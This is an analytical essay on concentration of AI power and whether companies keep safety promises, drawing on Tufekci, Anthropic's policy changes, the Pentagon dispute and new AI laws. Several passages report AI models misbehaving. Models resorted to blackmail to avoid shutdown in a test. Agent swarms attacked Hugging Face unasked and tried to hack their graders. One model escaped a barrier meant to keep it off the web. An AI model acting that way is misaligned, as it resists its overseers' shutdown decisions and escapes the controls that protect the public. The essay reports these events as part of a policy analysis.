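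Accounts of the cause differ. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. xAI said that a code update had made Grok rely too heavily on posts by X users, according to a photo caption in the San Juan Daily Star's reprint of Tufekci's column, *Musk’s chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That’s not the scariest part*. Gizmodo's *The Day Grok Tried to Be Human* adds that the fault lasted 16 hours and that xAI traced it to an attempt to make the chatbot sound more human. Tufekci blamed the new line about political incorrectness. xAI removed that line, but it had changed several things at once, so her explanation is plausible but unproven.

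In her July column, *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, Tufekci argued that because language models are plausibility engines whose training data includes the worst of the internet, a company can only nudge them away from it. She pointed out that Google's Gemini, instructed not to skew white and male, had produced images of Black Nazis and female popes. In her view, training a model only on the best peer-reviewed science would not fix this. She later made an exception for work that a machine can check, but that doesn't help much here, because software can't settle most questions about immigration or South African politics.

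Tufekci wrote in the column that people have "somehow adjusted" to machines that talk. She worries that they will believe the machine no matter who wrote its instructions. The Everett Herald wrote the subheading "Our acceptance is scarier" for its version of the column.

Her May and July columns are in tension. If companies can only nudge their models, an owner can't easily use one to tell the public exactly what to think. Grok contradicted a claim that Musk was promoting, and the cruder attempts to change it caused a scandal within hours. But people notice clumsy changes, whereas a chatbot that slightly favored its owner's businesses, or was slightly more critical of one party, could run for months without anyone being sure it was biased. Publishing the prompt helps only partly, because a company can also shape its model in training.

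Musk has since announced that X would drop the hand-written rules in its recommendation system and have Grok read the posts instead, according to Tech Policy Press. One owner's model would then both answer users' questions and choose what they see. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, cites reports that Grok searched for Musk's views before answering questions on controversial topics. X's existing ranking had already moved users' policy views slightly to the right in the seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

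Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, sees the problem as centralisation. In his article there, *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X*, he argues that anyone who controls a chatbot's settings will almost inevitably adjust them to suit themselves. He thinks Grok can change which ideas seem reasonable to its users, though he doesn't expect it to turn them into Nazis. He wants systems that let users choose their own values, sources and filters. One reader commented that people had chosen Grok even though they already had other chatbots, including ones they could run themselves.

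### Is AI a winner-take-all market?

One owner's bias matters less when more people use other chatbots. Tufekci's AI and Society Lab at Princeton predicts in its research summary that "a few large corporations will own a speaking machine" that gives advice and companionship to billions. The lab says the machine's persuasive powers could go to "the highest bidder or strongest government". The summary also includes the forecast about advertising that Yin noted at NeurIPS.

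Social media became a winner-take-all market, where advantages of size leave one or a few firms with most of the business. This happened largely because of network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join. People used Facebook because their friends did, and a better-designed rival was useless to them if nobody was on it. Chatbots mostly lack this effect, since ChatGPT doesn't write someone a better cover letter when their friends use it too.

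Other advantages of size may take its place, most obviously computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 3,000-fold in five years. The largest AI data centre it lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost about $35 billion. Few companies can raise that much, and fewer could match Anthropic's spending commitments. Data may help the leaders too, because a company with a billion users can learn from their questions and complaints, and a chatbot that stores years of someone's conversations is harder to leave.

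Distribution favours companies that were already large, because they can add AI to products people already use and don't have to persuade anybody to visit a new website. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* describes how Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Android and Chrome, and how Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows. Meta's assistant is in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger.

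So far, ChatGPT, the market leader, has been losing share. The table shows estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb of each chatbot's share of worldwide visits to chatbot websites. The February figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026). The October figures come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which counts only the seven largest chatbots.

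| Chatbot | February 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 75.7% | 61.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.7% | 24.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | under 3% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

Counts of web visits leave out phone apps, but a separate estimate of users looks similar. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives ChatGPT 46.4% at the end of May, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%.

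OpenAI and Google together had about 81% of visits in both February 2025 and October 2026, so "a few large corporations" is still an accurate description. But the market has not locked in a winner. ChatGPT lost 19 points of share over those 20 months, mostly to Google. Claude's growth also shows that a company can gain users without owning a search engine or a phone operating system.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large cloud companies, even though Google also competes with Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half. It thinks their combined share could rise a lot within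 a few years, which would leave less for everyone else.

### What open models change

The strongest evidence against concentration comes from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, and said it had spent far less. It published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download and run it. Tufekci used this example the next month in a Times column, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025), to argue that the United States could never have contained AI by restricting chip exports. Some AI models fit on a USB stick, she reasoned, so a government can't guard them the way it guards enriched uranium. She called containment a "self-serving fiction" that suited American companies because it held back their competitors.

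Events since then have partly supported her. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Chip restrictions may contribute to that gap, but they have not stopped developers from matching what the leaders could do earlier in the year. Amar Bhide (2025) argued in Project Syndicate that cheaper models free developers from depending on subsidies from large operators who want to lock them in. Frontier models keep getting more expensive, but Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

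Open models have done less to change where people go for answers. DeepSeek's own chatbot had 3.2% of web visits in February 2026. That figure excludes the many businesses that build products on open models, but most people still use a well-known chatbot.

In the same column, Tufekci asked how corporations and governments could use existing AI to "entrench their dominance". This is consistent with her saying that nobody can monopolise it. Cheap open models weaken her claim about the power of AI companies, because they give the public alternatives to Grok and ChatGPT, but they strengthen her claim about the power of those who use AI. An employer can run its search for union organisers on its own computers, where no AI company can refuse the job or even know about it. If AI only has to be good enough, the employer doesn't need the latest model.

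This is why Tufekci would restrict uses of AI rather than try to contain the technology. She told Bremmer that governments could ban facial recognition on phones just as they ban heavy metals in food. Such a ban would apply to the employer as well as to OpenAI, though finding out why someone wasn't promoted is far harder than testing food for lead.

### The printing press

Tufekci's NeurIPS keynote poses a problem for her fear that a few companies will hold too much power. According to Yin, one mistake she listed was assuming that the people who hold power now will control a new technology. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press as a way to produce more Bibles and indulgences, but Martin Luther's followers used it to split the Church. In 2012 many people assumed that Democrats would always be better at using social media, and within four years that looked foolish. According to The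 Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025), she had told an MIT audience that believing a technology will be "your tool and your tool alone" is the most naive thought in history.

If that is right, the dominance of OpenAI and Google in 2026 is weak evidence of who will hold power in 2040. Yet her lab's forecast that a few large corporations will own the speaking machine seems to rest on the assumption she warned about.

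The difference between her two examples removes some of the conflict. Nobody owned printing, and anyone with enough money could buy a press, so the Church could not cut Luther off from it. Facebook had an owner, and Mark Zuckerberg kept control of the company even after Democrats lost their advantage in using it. The history therefore suggests that parties, governments and employers should not expect a lasting advantage from AI, but it is less reassuring about the firms that run the chatbots. A closed chatbot is more like Facebook, while an open-weight model is more like a press. Her argument depends more on which of these most people end up using than on the history.

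She also doesn't think that spreading power more widely would make the change peaceful. In her NeurIPS abstract, she says that the religious wars after printing caused proportionally more deaths than all later major wars and pandemics combined. This attributes a lot to the press, since the Thirty Years' War, the worst of those wars, began more than 160 years after Gutenberg and had dynastic causes as well as religious ones. But the claim explains why she expects AI to be destabilising whoever controls it. Elon University reports that she told students it makes little sense to talk about putting AI in "good hands" or "bad hands".

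### Demand for surveillance

Tufekci also argues that this instability could concentrate power. If AI can fake any video, voice or document, people will want some other proof of what is real and who is human. According to Klenske, she told radiologists that her nightmare is "less Terminator and more Big Brother". She gave the example of teachers who make students write essays on camera to show that they did the work. If a whole society responded the same way, people could end up asking for centralised surveillance.

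The companies that helped cause the problem might profit from solving it. According to the Fulbright Commission, Tufekci raised the possibility in her London lecture of using iris scans to prove that someone is human, which would leave a handful of technology companies holding billions of biometric records. This fits the lesson of the printing press, because today's institutions could lose control and frightened people could then hand more of it to whoever promised order.

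The warning is a forecast, and having students write essays on camera is weak evidence for it. People can also ask for proof without surveillance. A school can have students write by hand in a supervised room, and a bank can call a customer back on a known number. Tufekci thinks there are technical alternatives too, including zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. She cites the precedent of public-key cryptography, which let strangers communicate securely for the first time. However, she told the students at Elon that the tools for verifying photos and videos without giving up privacy are "just barely developed", while cameras and iris scanners are already on sale.

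## Do safety promises survive competition?

AI companies publicly promise to test their systems, limit them and sometimes withhold them. Tufekci gives such promises little weight. In her 2017 talk, she said she had read many well-intentioned statements by the people who run Facebook and Google, and did not think they were deliberately polarising anyone. She said what mattered was "the structures and business models they're building". If she is right, a company will keep its safety promises only while it can afford to, unless a law or contract makes them binding. She was talking about advertising-funded platforms, so applying her principle to OpenAI's governance or Anthropic's safety policy is an inference.

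In her 2023 interview with GZERO Media, Tufekci relayed a warning from Jacinda Ardern, who as New Zealand's prime minister had brought governments and technology companies together after the 2019 Christchurch mosque massacre. Ardern had told her that guardrails are hard to add late, because companies create "facts on the ground" and make money from them, and governments then hesitate to interfere. A promise that companies keep for a few years can therefore do harm if it leads a government to delay adding guardrails.

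### OpenAI's ads and its board

Sam Altman's change of mind about advertising fits the principle, though he had never promised to avoid it. He had called ads in AI "uniquely unsettling", but OpenAI began selling them in ChatGPT while facing heavy losses. It has since made firmer promises about the ads, including that they would be clearly labeled, but a company can weaken a label gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, recalls in *AI #155* that Google once kept its ads in a separate column with a different font, then moved them to the top of the search results.

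OpenAI's corporate structure was a more serious commitment. A nonprofit board controlled the commercial company, and OpenAI had capped its investors' profits. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, describe how Altman toured the world presenting this arrangement as a safeguard against reckless development. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. The board fired him that November. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft took his side, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not run the company without its employees and its largest investor.

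In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would in effect have ended the nonprofit's control, saying that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped the plan to end that control. The deal it completed in October removed the cap on profits and made the business a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors, probably because the two attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court, whereas nobody could have enforced what Altman told Bloomberg.

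### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original version as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the first version stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

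On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy separates the safeguards the company will pursue whatever its rivals do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress on them. It reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

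Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it faced "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own post, Anthropic put more weight on how hard it is to measure danger. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high, and by the time slower laboratory trials finish, more powerful models are available. Some of the strictest safeguards are also more than any one company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

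These are real difficulties, but a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could also take that as a reason to wait. Anthropic did err on the side of caution while doing so didn't threaten its business. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards, at what it says was a reasonable cost. But before it reached the higher levels, where keeping its promise to pause might have meant losing its place in the market, it withdrew the promise. Tufekci's principle predicts this pattern.

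The policy nevertheless pushed Anthropic to build better software for blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions before February 2026 and five between then and July. Tufekci also wants regulators to revise their rules often, but a company that revises its own rules can relax them as soon as they become expensive.

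### The Pentagon and Mythos

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept its promise not to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human supervision. The Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with the company, wanted it to drop both limits. Amodei refused, and by Friday evening the administration had said that the entire federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need*. On 26 March a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, in an opinion that *AI #162* calls scathing.

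The contract was small for Anthropic, which had taken in seven times as much in the third quarter of 2025 alone. But the government's response went well beyond the contract, and Amodei held out while the threat grew. His limits were also narrow, since Anthropic was willing to do most other military work. Small Wars Journal (2026) criticises the company for putting Claude into defence intelligence work while Amodei warned the public about mass job losses. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up government business it could have kept.

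The dispute also complicates Tufekci's remedy, because a government was trying to remove the guardrails. She told Bremmer that she was hopeful because governments meant to act "as the representative of the people". In 2017, though, she had said that the thing to fear most was how people in power would use AI to control everyone else. The Pentagon's demands are closer to what she feared then. A former AI adviser to the Trump White House also described the conflict as dangerous in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026).

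Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is harder to interpret. The company announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave access to a group of technology companies instead of selling it to everyone. According to *The Pentagon vs. Claude*, the model had given Anthropic thousands of ways to exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Restricting access cost Anthropic sales, but a general release might have let criminals attack before anyone could fix the flaws, which would have been a commercial disaster too. The restriction also advertised how powerful Mythos was, and the government, which had been trying to cut Anthropic off, later allowed federal agencies to study the model.

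Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* argues that the company's safety process "doesn't prevent risky releases. It documents them," citing Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version and recommended against deploying it. Anthropic did more safety training and then released the model. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a safety process is supposed to fix faults before release. Anthropic also limited the release of Mythos.

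### A reputation for safety

Keeping a promise can also be good business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his version of this idea the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

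If Amodei is right, Tufekci's principle still holds, but it no longer implies that business pressure always makes companies less careful. Some evidence supports him. The standoff with the Pentagon made him a hero to many people, and Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites more than tripled between that February and October. Better models and coding tools may explain most of that rise, but the refusal at least did not stop it.

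People can reward only the safety they can see. A fight with the Pentagon makes headlines, but careful testing rarely does. Tech Trenches points out that in the main scenario of a test published by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so just as often, and the OpenAI and xAI models did so 80% of the time. Despite Anthropic's reputation for safety, its model behaved no better than its competitors' models. But a company interested only in its image would hardly have published the result.

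Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, thinks the warnings are publicity. He calls them "doom trolling" and compares Anthropic to a carmaker announcing that its trucks might burst into flames. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that recruits can influence rival companies but suspects that some of them praise safety practices mainly to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic's example encourages others to copy its precautions, which he considers far from adequate, and also to race towards more powerful AI.

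Selling shares to the public would increase pressure from investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to do so while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that going public will inevitably weaken the company's governance. Shareholders may accept the loss of a small Pentagon contract more readily than a long delay to a model that has cost billions to develop.

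### Stopping alone

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe. "[T]he developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," it wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). This comes close to conceding Tufekci's point, because it means competition can defeat a company's good intentions.

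The argument's flaw is that any company can use it at any time. It is also weaker the further ahead a company is. If the leader pauses for two months and its nearest rival is three months behind, the leader is still in front when it resumes. A company with no lead would fall behind at once. By September 2026, Karpf wrote, Anthropic was winning the race, so it had more room to slow down than in February.

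That month Amodei did call for slowing down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the software that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

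Amodei committed Anthropic to only one part of his plan without waiting for others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. The evaluators had started work by November. This is better than a promise that only the company checks, but it does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Amodei leaves limits on speed to agreements among companies and governments, and notes that some of those agreements would need government help to be legal.

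Executives also warn that slowing down would let China take the lead. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, dismisses the China argument as a "canard". Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The best Chinese models trail by some months, so the United States would probably keep its lead through a short delay for testing but could lose it in a pause of a year or more.

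### Early rules, often revised

Tufekci's solution is rules that bind every company at once. In the GZERO interview she compared AI rules with limits on heavy metals in food and paint. Manufacturers could sell some products more cheaply without such limits, she said, but society has decided that lifting them is "not a price worth paying". She did not think anyone knew enough to get AI rules right at the first attempt. She thought governments should work as companies do, trying something, seeing how it goes and trying again.

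Lead paint is an odd example of early regulation. The United States banned it from homes only in 1978, decades after doctors recognised the danger and several European countries restricted it, and then took another 30 years to tighten the limit from 600 parts per million to 90. By then the paint industry had already done much that was hard to reverse. This history supports Ardern's warning better than it supports the hope that regulators will act in time.

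Tufekci was hopeful in 2023 because so many governments were trying to act, citing President Biden's executive order on AI as one example. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Biden administration had also collected voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

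Three years later Trump asked for promises too. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that five chief executives and OpenAI's president signed the accord in September 2026. It calls for internal safety controls run by a dedicated team, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of the companies already did some of this. OpenAI had a barrier meant to keep the model behind the Hugging Face attack off the web, but the model got past it.

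Some duties are now law. The table draws on three 2026 articles: The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements and powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistle-blowers and report incidents within 15 days |
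| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

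The state laws mainly require disclosure. A developer must publish a safety framework, but it writes the framework itself, and none of the duties in the table sets a point at which it must stop training. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February. New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's penalties are much harder to ignore, because three per cent of a year's revenue at that pace would be about $2 billion.

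MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States in summer 2026 were still in testing. Rules about releasing a model safely would not have helped. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make the California and New York approach federal, require reports on the risks of models used inside a company, and allow emergency shutdown orders, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*.

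These laws also differ from Tufekci's model in what they regulate. Inspectors can measure the lead in a can of paint, but nobody can yet measure a model's danger that precisely, as Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests shows. Tufekci was sceptical in 2023 that governments could "just regulate the models", and her main example was a ban on a use, facial recognition. The EU AI Act comes closest to her example, because it also prohibits certain uses, including building facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. But the EU is slow. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

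Early rules may also protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors can and have more influence over what the rules contain. Lawfare notes that many bills treat AI as a fixed technology, and that Amodei himself has argued for sparing smaller companies. New York's law spares them through a revenue threshold, so the cost of compliance is a weak objection to it.

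The companies' influence over the rules is a bigger concern. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers it a more immediate danger than the disasters the companies warn about. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Transformer says that Anthropic has watered down bills in the past. Anthropic's recent proposals are tougher. In June 2026 it called for binding audits of frontier models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. In November Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying safety rules should not shield a company from lawsuits, which companies trying to escape responsibility would not normally ask for.

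His proposed limits on the speed of AI progress deserve more suspicion. He wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Unlike a limit on lead in paint, which leaves a new paint company free to overtake the old ones, a limit on how fast AI models can improve could keep the leading companies ahead while it lasted, unless it allowed those behind to catch up.
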